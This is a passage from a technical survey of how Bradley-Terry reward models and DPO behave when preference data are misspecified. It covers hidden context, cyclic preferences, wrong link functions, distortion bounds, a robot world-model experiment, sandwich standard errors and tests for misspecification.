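With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, an unrestricted policy trained on the fitted reward gives grant information 36% of the time. A policy trained on average utility would give it 57% of the time. Compared with that policy, the first leaves each low-income user 1.3 units of utility worse off and each high-income user 0.13 better off. Whether average utility is the right target is a separate question, because using it requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues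 also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Disagreement does not always change the ranking. If each person's utility is a shared average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the Borda count and average utility generally give the same order. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because all of the disagreement concerns one response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can differ from the order of average utility even when the majority in every pair chooses the response with the higher average.

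No other way of processing the same comparisons always recovers average utility. Suppose people always choose the response they like better, 60% prefer A by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B. The comparisons are the same however strongly the minority prefers B, but A has the higher average utility if that preference is worth 1 unit, and B does if it is worth 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty, and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained language models as reward models on each half and on the combined data, then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

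| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model has no information about which instruction an annotator was following, so its reward is a compromise between the two. Pooling changes the reward a great deal in the experiment, but almost any way of averaging the two objectives would give intermediate figures, so the experiment does not test the Borda result specifically.

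### Why the Borda result needs uniformly sampled pairs

When pairs occur with different frequencies, the condition at the minimum becomes

Σ_c w(a, c) [σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0.

The weights w(a, c) can differ from one response a to another, so there is no longer a single function S for all responses, and the proof fails.

It can be repaired if both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution μ. Then w(a, c) is proportional to μ(a)μ(c), and dividing by μ(a) leaves the same weights μ(c) for every a. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by their win rate against a response drawn from μ. This win rate is a weighted Borda count, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If the reference policy generates both responses, the win rate is against that policy.

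An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the learned ranking can depend on the distribution of comparisons. Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but everyone prefers red to green. If every pair is compared equally often, red therefore has the highest Borda count, and the fitted rewards predict that red beats blue 58% of the time when the true share is 40%. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the model ranks red above blue exactly when green, which nobody ranks first, makes up more than 20% of the responses.

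Gölz and colleagues know of no comparable rule for pairs that developers select in other ways, such as by matching a strong model's response with a weak one's.

### An experiment with language world models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested what Bradley-Terry training converges to in a setting where they knew the truth exactly. Their world model, a model that predicts the consequences of actions, was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with a rank-8 adapter to assign probabilities to 12 possible outcomes of a robot's push.

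In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube toward a goal, past an object it should not touch. Each outcome combines where the cube ends up, whether anything touches the protected object and whether the cube drops. Nine outcomes count as hazards. The model's input is a text description of the layout and the push, which leaves out the friction, the control delay and a small error in the stated gap. Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran all 80 combinations of these hidden quantities for each layout and push, which gave them the true probability of every outcome. After the model was trained on 399 pairs of layout and push, its estimates of the total hazard probability were off by 2.4 percentage points on average on unseen layouts.

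They then trained the model further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulator produced a real outcome, and a judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to the real one. Training used the Bradley-Terry loss with the model's own log probabilities as rewards, which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

The judge always truthfully picks the outcome closer to the real one, but the real outcome is hidden context, and an outcome can win comparisons without ever occurring. Suppose three outcomes lie on a line, and the two at the ends each occur half the time. When the left outcome occurs, the judge ranks left first, middle second and right last. When the right outcome occurs, the ranking is reversed. Each outcome therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. The Bradley-Terry optimum gives all three a probability of one third, although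 the middle one never occurs. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences perfectly, but the fitted score does not measure how probable an outcome is.

The language model behaved similarly. With 64 comparisons per condition, the probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred in that condition rose from 0.8% to 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. Across all dataset sizes, it was between 33% and 43%. In a control that used the same comparisons but a likelihood that accounted for the judge's rule, it stayed below 1.4%. The outcome the model gave the highest probability was usually still the right one.

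Scarce data does not explain the shift. Before training, the researchers computed the optimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, which assigns 37.9% probability to outcomes that never occur. As they increased the data from 16 to 1,024 comparisons per condition, the trained model's total variation distance from this optimum fell from 15 percentage points to between 8 and 9. (Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to make two distributions equal.) The model remained at least 34 points from the true distribution.

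The experiments also covered five sampling laws for the candidates. In four of them, a share of the candidates was drawn uniformly from the 12 outcomes and the rest from the starting model's predictions. The fifth centred the candidates on the true distribution. The table compares Bradley-Terry training with the control that was given the judge's rule, for two runs each.

| Sampling law | Extra probability on outcomes that never occur (points) | Utility lost per decision (points) |
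|---|---|---|
| 5% uniform | 33.8, 40.1 | 6.9, 6.3 |
| 20% uniform (main experiment) | 38.5, 42.5 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| 50% uniform | 38.3, 38.1 | 1.8, 2.5 |
| 100% uniform | 37.8, 37.7 | 1.9, 2.6 |
| Centred on the true distribution | 38.2, 36.5 | 2.7, 2.3 |

The sampling law barely changed how much probability moved to the wrong outcomes, but it did affect how the optimum ranked the outcomes. In the main experiment, that ranking differed from the Borda count ranking in 107 of the 153 conditions where the true hazard probability was neither 0 nor 1. Shi, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to non-uniform sampling. Ties may also have contributed, because the loss leaves them out. Pairs that often tie therefore carry less weight, and a pair's weight is no longer the product μ(a)μ(c).

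The last column comes from a rule under which the robot carries out a push if the predicted hazard probability is at most 23%, a threshold the researchers chose for the original model. The utility of a push is its probability of success minus three times its probability of a hazard, in percentage points, and a rejected push has zero utility. Bradley-Terry training raised the share of wrongly rejected pushes from 1.7% to about 13%. Utility averaged 10.3 points per decision, compared with 13.4 for the control. On unseen conditions, the loss was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

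Choosing a new threshold removed this loss, but doing so requires the true probabilities, which comparisons were supposed to replace. Whether the Bradley-Terry model does worse than the control also depends on how heavily hazards are weighted. When a hazard was weighted nine times as heavily as a success, the Bradley-Terry model did 5 to 6 points better than the control, because overestimating hazards acted as a safety margin.

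Four of the 12 outcomes are physically impossible, such as a cube that drops below the table and comes to rest on top of it. When Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed these and retrained, Bradley-Terry training still put 29 points more probability than the control on outcomes that never occurred. The average utility loss fell to 0.6 points, and the interval across six runs included zero. The evidence that the probabilities are distorted is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the distortion lowers utility.

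The experiment used one small model and one judge, and it left out the reference policy that DPO normally uses. If the accurate starting model had been the reference policy, the optimum for an unrestricted policy would have been proportional to π_ref(y) b(y)^(1/β), where b is the optimum in the experiment. Outcomes that the starting model almost never predicts would have stayed rare unless β was very small. Among the other outcomes, probability would still have shifted toward those that win comparisons, so the KL penalty would have changed the error without removing it.

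### Cyclic preferences

Majority preferences can also form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks three colours in the order red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough. Having no cycles is a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry because it concerns only which response wins.

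When each pair appears equally often in the data, the three colours have the same Borda count, so the fitted rewards are equal and an exact optimiser returns the reference policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that in practice, random variation in training would give one colour a slightly higher reward and bias the policy toward it. Uneven data can have a much larger effect. If annotators never compare green with red, the fitted reward for red is log 2 higher than for blue, and the reward for blue is log 2 higher than for green. The preference model then predicts that red beats green 80% of the time, when the true share is 33%. A developer could put any of the three colours first by choosing which pair to leave out.

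### A wrong link function

The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability, and in the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function. Sun and colleagues note that if the difference between an annotator's two biases is normally distributed instead of logistic, the link is the cumulative normal curve Φ, which gives the older Thurstone model. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy.

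How much a wrong link function matters depends on how developers choose the pairs. Suppose all annotators share one true reward, and their probability of preferring one response over another rises with the reward gap. A better response then beats every opponent more often than a worse one does, so it has a higher weighted Borda count. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from one distribution and fit a separate score for each response, the wrong link cannot change the fitted order.

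Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences generated with a different link function changes the gaps between rewards. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the true link is normal, and all pairs are equally common. The fitted gaps are then both 1.73 instead of 1, which affects the policy in the same way as dividing the KL penalty β by 1.73. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best response gets 83% of the probability instead of 67%.

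With other pairings, the order can also be wrong. Suppose annotators compare only A with C, C with D, and D with B, and the true rewards are 0 for C, 1 for D, 1.9 for A and 2 for B. Annotators choose A over C with probability Φ(1.9) = 97.1%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3.52 in a logistic model. They choose D over C and B over D with probability Φ(1) = 84.1% each, which gives two gaps of 1.67 and puts B 3.34 above C. The fitted reward therefore ranks A above B, even though it predicts the choice probability for every compared pair exactly.

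*Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes a method that does not need to know the link, tested a mismatch between the true and assumed links. Most of the existing algorithms, including online DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model, did significantly worse when the true link was linear and they assumed a logistic one. The paper attributes this to errors in the learned reward, which is consistent with the calculations above.

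### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues bound how much average utility a method can lose by pooling preferences from different users. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))). They write β for k, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. At k = 4.6, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations.

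If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.3 at k = 4.6. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons reveal nothing. For example, suppose 19% of users have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. The other 81% have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the rest. Every pair of responses then splits users almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the data give no clue about which one it is. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so many weak preferences can balance a few strong ones with more total utility behind them.

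Nash learning from human feedback achieves this optimal guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Its guarantee follows from a linear bound on the logistic curve,

σ(k(u − v)) − ½ ≤ k(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k.

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the bound over users and responses therefore shows that the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times that of the best policy, which is a fraction 1/D of it because D = 1/(4ℓ).

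Two-stage RLHF does worse. Without a KL constraint, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest weighted Borda count. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the linear bound twice, so they can only guarantee a distortion of at most D², or about 5.5 at k = 4.6. For large k, they prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about k, twice the optimum.

A KL constraint can make the loss grow exponentially with k, as in a construction with three responses.

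| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Win rate against c | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

In a direct comparison, 70% of users choose a over b. But if c is more than about 112 times as common in the data as either a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c, and b gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never produces c, a KL limit of log 2 prevents the policy from moving to c but still allows any split between a and b. RLHF then picks b and gets an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.21. At k = 10, the loss in a similar construction is a factor of about 600. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis because the policy class is unrestricted. If developers can choose pairs in a correlated way, the loss is unbounded.

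These are worst cases. The construction requires the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set. Adding the same positive amount to all of a user's utilities doesn't change their choices, but it brings the ratio closer to 1.

Measured losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured average utility from held-out ratings. For the worst-off group of users, Nash learning had a mean distortion of 1.28. A policy that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08.

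### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not have to predict choice probabilities. If it ranks responses correctly, it is an increasing transformation of the true reward, so the same response scores highest under both. They say this is enough for sampling-based optimisation, where a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

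Ranking the responses correctly isn't sufficient for KL-penalised training, because π⋆ depends on exp(r/β) and therefore on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the first section's example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. At β = 1, the intended policy gives the best response 53% of the time. A reward model with scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 has the right order, but the resulting policy gives the best response 37% of the time and the second-best 50%. A smaller β helps only once it is well below the fitted gap of 0.1 between the top two responses. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on these scores gives the best response 64% of the time, while the intended policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

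The right order still guarantees some improvement if the policy class is unrestricted. For one prompt, the change in expected true reward is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov(r, exp(r̂/β))/Z,

where the covariance is taken under the reference policy and Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)]. If r̂ increases with r, the covariance cannot be negative, so expected reward cannot fall.

This guarantee fails for a restricted policy class. Suppose four equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, and training can only shift probability between the outer pair (the first and last responses) and the middle pair. The middle pair is better, with an average reward of 1.5 against 1.25. A reward model with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4 ranks all four responses correctly but gives the outer pair an average of 2 against 1.5, so training shifts probability toward the worse pair.

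The size of the gaps also determines how often a policy gives the response that a minority prefers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that with two responses, the optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO is proportional to π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β), where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. If 60% prefer the first response and the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy gives that response 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The policy at β = 0.1 is the intended one if the other 40% of choices were noisy judgments of a shared reward, but if they came from people with different needs, it almost never gives those people the response they prefer.

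Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that matches the annotations often enough must rank responses correctly by true reward. For the result to hold with 90% probability, the reward model would have to match more than 98.5% of annotations, which is unrealistic because the annotators in the summary study by Rafailov and colleagues agreed with each other only 65–87% of the time. The proof also assumes that all annotators share one true utility. In the grant example, where they don't, a reward model that ranks essay advice first matches more annotators' preferences than one that ranks the responses by average utility.

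## Standard errors and tests for misspecified preference models

The limits in the previous sections assume unlimited comparisons. A developer with a finite dataset gets an estimate somewhere near the limit, and needs to know how near it is and whether the data contain any sign that the limit itself is wrong. The developer can use the sandwich covariance to estimate how near it is, even when the model is misspecified, and specification tests to look for signs that the limit is wrong, though these tests are less reliable.

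### Deriving the sandwich covariance

Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on one comparison and θ̂ the value that minimises the average loss over N independent comparisons. Let θ* be the pseudo-true parameter. The derivation, which Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, sets out for students, starts from the fact that the average gradient is zero at θ̂. Expanding that gradient around θ* gives

0 ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) + A(θ̂ − θ*), where A = E[∇²ℓ(θ*)]

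is the expected curvature of the loss. Solving for the error gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −A⁻¹ (1/N) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*).

Each gradient has mean zero at θ*, because θ* minimises the expected loss. By the central limit theorem, their average is approximately normal with variance B/N, where B = E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] is the variance of one gradient. Therefore

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/N,

with B as the filling between two slices of A⁻¹. The square root of a diagonal entry is the standard error of that parameter. In practice, analysts estimate both matrices from the data at θ̂.

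The usual formula for maximum likelihood is shorter, A⁻¹/N, and it is right only if A = B. That equality follows from the fact that a model's probabilities sum to one at every θ. Differentiating Σ q_θ(y) = 1 twice gives

Σ q_θ(y) ∇log q_θ(y) ∇log q_θ(y)ᵀ = −Σ q_θ(y) ∇²log q_θ(y).

Both sides of the identity are averages under the model. If the data come from q_θ*, the left side is B and the right side is A. If they come from another distribution, the identity still holds for the model, but A and B are averages under the true distribution and need not be equal. Luo and Ji (2026) point out in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* that collecting more data does not close the gap between the two variance formulas.

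### Both matrices for a Bradley-Terry fit

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. The model predicts that the first response wins with probability q = σ(θ·z), and the true probability is p. If c is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, the gradient of the loss is −(c − q)z and the curvature is q(1 − q)zzᵀ. With pair weights w,

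A = Σ w q(1 − q) zzᵀ,

B = Σ w [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] zzᵀ.

The bracket in B is the average squared residual, which equals q(1 − q) when p = q. Subtracting gives

B − A = Σ w (p − q)(1 − 2q) zzᵀ.

The model's overconfidence on a pair raises B relative to A and underconfidence lowers it, so the two errors can cancel.

In a fit with a separate score for each response, z has a 1 for the first response, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use this coding to write the model as a logistic regression in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The entry of A for two different responses is −w q(1 − q) for that pair, and each diagonal entry is the sum of w q(1 − q) over the pairs that include that response. B has the same layout, with the average squared residual in place of q(1 − q). Every row of A and B sums to zero because adding a constant to all the scores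 changes no prediction, so an analyst has to fix one score before inverting A.

The three-response spelling example has one parameter, so A and B are single numbers. With β = 1, 1,000 comparisons, and pair 1–3 ten times as common as each of the other pairs, the formulas give the following.

| Pair | z | True p | Predicted q | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 27% | 69% | 0.071 | 0.125 |
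| 1–3 | 1 | 73% | 60% | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| 2–3 | −1 | 88% | 40% | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.291 | 0.331 |

The usual standard error is 1/√(1,000 × 0.291) = 0.059, and the sandwich standard error is √(0.331/1,000)/0.291 = 0.062. DPO's estimate is about 0.40, so the 95% sandwich interval is 0.28 to 0.52. The interval is valid because about 95% of such datasets would give an interval containing the limit of 0.40. But it excludes every negative value, and only negative values raise expected reward. With 100,000 comparisons, the interval would shrink to between 0.39 and 0.41.

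The sandwich standard error assumes that the number of comparisons of each pair is random. Buja and colleagues show that sampling error in a misspecified regression comes from both noise in the outcomes and chance variation in which inputs the sample contains. In this example, noisy choices account for 0.238 of B, and variation in the pair counts accounts for the remaining 0.093. If the developer had fixed the counts in advance, only the noise in the choices would contribute, and the standard error would be 0.053, smaller than the usual one.

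Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, argue that analysts should normally treat the inputs as fixed, since a wrong model can only approximate the truth where there are data. They also question using the sandwich standard error when misspecification is mild. They simulated 20,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes between 50 and 200, with barely detectable departures from a straight line. The usual standard error was closer to the true one in every configuration, because the sandwich estimate varied so much between samples. This extra noise is small with thousands of comparisons and few parameters, but it may not be for reward models, which have many parameters.

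### Comparisons that share an annotator or a prompt

The formula for B assumes that comparisons are independent. Two choices by the same annotator usually are not, since a person who likes long answers will favour them every time. Two comparisons for the same prompt may also share whatever is unusual about that prompt. The remedy is to add up the gradients within each cluster before squaring them:

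B = (1/N) Σ_g E[(Σ_{i in g} ∇ℓᵢ)(Σ_{i in g} ∇ℓᵢ)ᵀ],

where g runs over annotators or prompts. If each annotator labels m comparisons and any two of their gradients have correlation ρ, this multiplies B by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 20 annotators supplied 50 comparisons each in the spelling example, and ρ is only 0.05. B is then 3.45 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.062 to 0.116. This correction is much larger than the one for misspecification, and the interval still contains only positive values, from 0.17 to 0.63.

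Luo and Ji stress that the effective sample size is the number of clusters, which must be large enough for the variance estimate to be stable. With few annotators, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely adjusting the degrees of freedom. A dataset in the standard format of prompt, preferred response and rejected response doesn't record who made each choice, so its users can cluster by prompt but not by annotator.

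### Freedman's objection and the reply

David Freedman argued in 2006 that robust, or "sandwich", standard errors give little protection against serious misspecification. In his article, reprinted as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), he reasons that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but it does not correct bias, and the parameter being estimated is probably meaningless, except perhaps as a descriptive statistic.

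The spelling example fits the objection closely. The sandwich widens the interval by about 7%, but the estimate is 1.4, or more than 22 standard errors, away from the best policy in the class (θ ≈ −1.0). The example is in one way worse than Freedman suggests, because the two standard errors are almost equal even though the model is badly wrong, so a developer who compared them would find little cause for concern.

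Buja and colleagues reply that the projection is a legitimate quantity in its own right. A least-squares slope describes the line that best fits the data, whether or not the true relationship is linear, just as a mean describes a distribution of any shape. The model is used only to suggest which loss to minimise. On this view the estimator is not biased, because it converges to the quantity it is defined to measure, and the analyst must decide whether that quantity is worth knowing.

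For preference models, the answer depends on how θ is used. θ = 0.40 has the lowest expected loss in the class for predicting which response annotators will choose on the same mix of pairs, but as a policy it is worse than not training at all. It is also not well-specified in the sense of Buja and colleagues, because it changes with the pair weights and so reflects the makeup of the dataset as well as the annotators' preferences.

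### Leaderboards and judges

Most published work on statistical inference from preference data concerns leaderboards, which compare whole language models instead of individual responses and give each model one score. Leaderboards have few parameters and many comparisons, so the theory fits them better than it fits reward models.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, explicitly define the projection as the quantity to estimate. For each prompt, they take the log odds of one model beating another for every pair of models. They then fit the differences in scores to these log odds by least squares, weighting every pair equally, and average the scores over prompts. The result is the true average score if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Even under misspecification, it is well defined and does not depend on how often voters compared each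 pair. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the target scores are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. Maximum likelihood gives nearly the same scores when the pairs are equally common, but its predicted probability that A beats B ranges from 39% to 70% as the frequencies change.

Frauen and colleagues can estimate the preference probabilities with any machine-learning method, because a correction term removes most of the effect of errors in those estimates and makes the confidence intervals valid. Their method requires every pair of items to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, which is feasible for a few dozen models but not for all the responses a language model could write.

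Pair frequencies that change during data collection, as they do in online DPO, cause a further problem. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) studies this problem for bandit data, where an algorithm picks each option based on earlier outcomes. Earlier methods reweight such data to stabilise the variance, but this changes what the estimator converges to only if the model is wrong. Leiner and colleagues therefore define the target as the best fit under a fixed evaluation policy, which is a stated distribution over options. Each observation must then be weighted by its probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability when the algorithm collected it.

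Freedman's concern arises in practice when judges respond to something other than quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that act as judges. Its Bradley-Terry model gives each judge a sensitivity, the factor by which a quality gap is multiplied to give that judge's log odds. Many judges favour whichever response comes first. Showing each pair in both orders balances the votes, but the model is still misspecified. The averaged choice probability is a mixture of two logistic curves, one for each order, and near equal quality it is flatter than either curve at its steepest. If D is the difference between how often a judge picks the first and the second of two equally good responses, the fitted sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true one. A judge who picks the first response 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and appears to have about 36% of its actual sensitivity.

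Data from 15 judges followed this prediction closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. The error also changed the rankings. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the fit without a position term ranked claude-v1 first, but adding the term put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes. A robust interval around the scores from the fit without the term would have been valid for a quantity that mixes quality with display order. Liu and colleagues add terms for position, response length and a judge's own model family, then compute intervals clustered by prompt. In simulations with known parameters, these intervals covered the true values 94.4–95.2% of the time.

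Human annotators differ in more ways than this, and the theory of these other differences is less developed. In a September 2026 review, Fang and colleagues describe many of the statistical foundations for models with annotator-specific effects as largely open.

Standard errors also don't measure sensitivity to particular votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) searches for the smallest set of votes that would change a leaderboard. In a dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, removing five well-chosen votes changed the top model. The search approximates each vote's influence as A⁻¹∇ℓ/N, and the squares of these influences add up to the sandwich variance. The influences of random votes mostly cancel, but an adversary can choose votes that all shift the scores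 in the same direction.

This kind of stability is not evidence that the model is right, either. In the spelling example, the estimate of 0.40 has the wrong sign, yet a developer would have to delete about 220 of the 1,000 comparisons, starting with the most influential, to bring it down to zero. The leaderboard's top position is more fragile because the leading models are close.

### What is missing for full-size networks

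For a neural reward model or DPO, the reward is a nonlinear function of θ. If h is the predicted reward gap, the curvature gains a second term:

A = E[q(1 − q) ∇h ∇hᵀ] − E[(c − q) ∇²h].

The second term vanishes when the model's predicted probability is correct for every pair, since c − q then averages zero for each pair. In a misspecified model the term may not vanish, so leaving it out, as common approximations do, may give the wrong sandwich covariance matrix.

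Inverting A is the harder problem. If a model has 7 billion parameters and the first term is estimated from 170,000 comparisons, that term has rank at most 170,000. Nearly every direction in parameter space leaves the predictions on the training pairs unchanged to first order, so A⁻¹ does not exist. A pseudo-inverse can still give a standard error for a quantity that is constant along those directions, such as the predicted preference on a training pair. The prediction for a new prompt may vary along them, in which case the data do not constrain it.

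Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, would make the matrix invertible but would not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues note that when several parameter values give identical predictions in their much smaller model, the penalty rather than the data determines the estimate. An interval computed with weight decay would partly reflect the penalty.

The derivation also assumes that there is a single minimum and that training reaches it. As earlier sections explained, two different policies can fit equally well, and a network that can rank every training pair correctly has no finite minimum. Developers normally stop before convergence, when the average gradient is not zero. A sandwich covariance at one solution also cannot measure how much the result would change with another random seed. Frauen and colleagues say that valid intervals are generally difficult to obtain when a flexible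 model such as a neural network supplies the Bradley-Terry scores. The bootstrap, which retrains on resampled data, avoids inverting A and captures some of the variation from optimisation, but its results still centre on the wrong target. Luo and Ji typically use 200 refits, which few developers could afford for a large model.

### Tests for misspecification

A test for misspecification checks whether the residuals c − q average zero after multiplication by some function m of the pair. The expected value is Σ w m (p − q), which is zero for every m if the model is right. Fitting the model already forces it to zero for m = z, so a test needs a different m, and it will miss any error that is uncorrelated with that m. Tauchen (1985), in *Diagnostic testing and evaluation of maximum likelihood models*, put many classical tests in one framework of this kind, and Newey (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood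 Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests*, analysed their power to detect a wrong model.

**The information-matrix test.** White proposed testing whether A = B, which by the formula for B − A is the same as choosing m = (1 − 2q)zzᵀ. In the spelling example the difference is 0.040, about six times its standard error with 1,000 comparisons, so the test would easily reject the model. But the test fails completely when pair 1–3 is 3.65 times as common as each of the others. DPO then stays at θ = 0 and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figures are 27%, 73% and 88%. Every squared residual is exactly ¼, so A equals B and the test cannot detect the error however much data there is. Size also limits the test in practice, since with 4,096 features the two matrices have about 8.4 million distinct entries to compare.

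A related test by Buja and colleagues compares the robust and usual variances for one coefficient at a time. In simulations by Davison and colleagues, it detected misspecification in 6–8% of datasets, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, while two older tests designed for the specific defects detected it in 44–67%.

**Refitting under different pair weights.** If the model is right, changing the weights alters the estimate only through sampling noise. For the spelling data, refitting with equal weights moves the estimate from 0.40 to −0.43, a change of about 13 standard errors. Buja and colleagues use the bootstrap to judge whether such changes are larger than sampling noise would explain. They consider misspecification nearly universal, so they focus on which coefficients it affects and where.

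In their homelessness data, this diagnostic gave very different results from a comparison of standard errors. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents changed sign under reweighting, although its sandwich and usual standard errors differed by only 7%. The coefficient on the percentage of industrial land was the most stable, although its sandwich standard error was 84% above the usual one, the largest gap of any variable. Unequal noise across census tracts can affect the standard errors without affecting the slope. The variance of a binary choice is determined by its probability, so A = B whenever the comparisons are independent and the model's probabilities are correct.

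Refitting does not detect errors that no parameter can correct. For example, the earlier model must give B and C the same reward, so refitting misses its error on B against C. For a language model, each set of weights also requires another training run, and differences due to the random seed may hide a small change.

A developer can check calibration by grouping held-out comparisons by type of pair and testing whether the predicted win rate in each group matches the observed one. This test sets m = 1 within the group and 0 outside it. For pair 1–2 in the spelling data, the two rates differ by 42 points. With about 83 comparisons of that pair, the standard error is roughly five points, so the difference is easy to detect.

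Real datasets usually compare each pair only once, so a type has to pool many pairs, for example all pairs where one response is much longer. The developer must also order the two responses meaningfully, such as longer first, since a random order makes both rates close to 50%. Errors within a group can offset each other. Grouping by predicted probability, a common way to check calibration, would put response 1 over 3 and response 3 over 2 together, because the model predicts 60% for both. The observed rate for the group is 68%, which looks like a modest error even though response 3 beats response 2 only 12% of the time.

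Fang and colleagues also point to tests of strong stochastic transitivity, which examine the preferences rather than a particular fit. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, this condition requires A to beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. The Bradley-Terry model implies it, so preferences that violate it cannot follow the model. The 70%, 70%, 60% example would fail because 60% is below 70%. The college-admissions example would pass, with rates of 59%, 78% and 88%, even though no reward function fits it exactly. The spelling example would pass too, because its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and only the policy class is wrong. The test needs comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt, which many datasets lack.

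The table applies the three tests of a fitted model to the worked examples, assuming unlimited data and a separate calibration check for each pair.

| Example | Information matrix | Refitting | Calibration by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, pair 1–3 ten times as common | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Spelling, pair 1–3 3.65 times as common | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Equal rewards for B and C; only A–B and B–C compared | Misses | Misses | Detects |
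| Spelling, only pair 1–3 compared | Misses | Misses | Misses |

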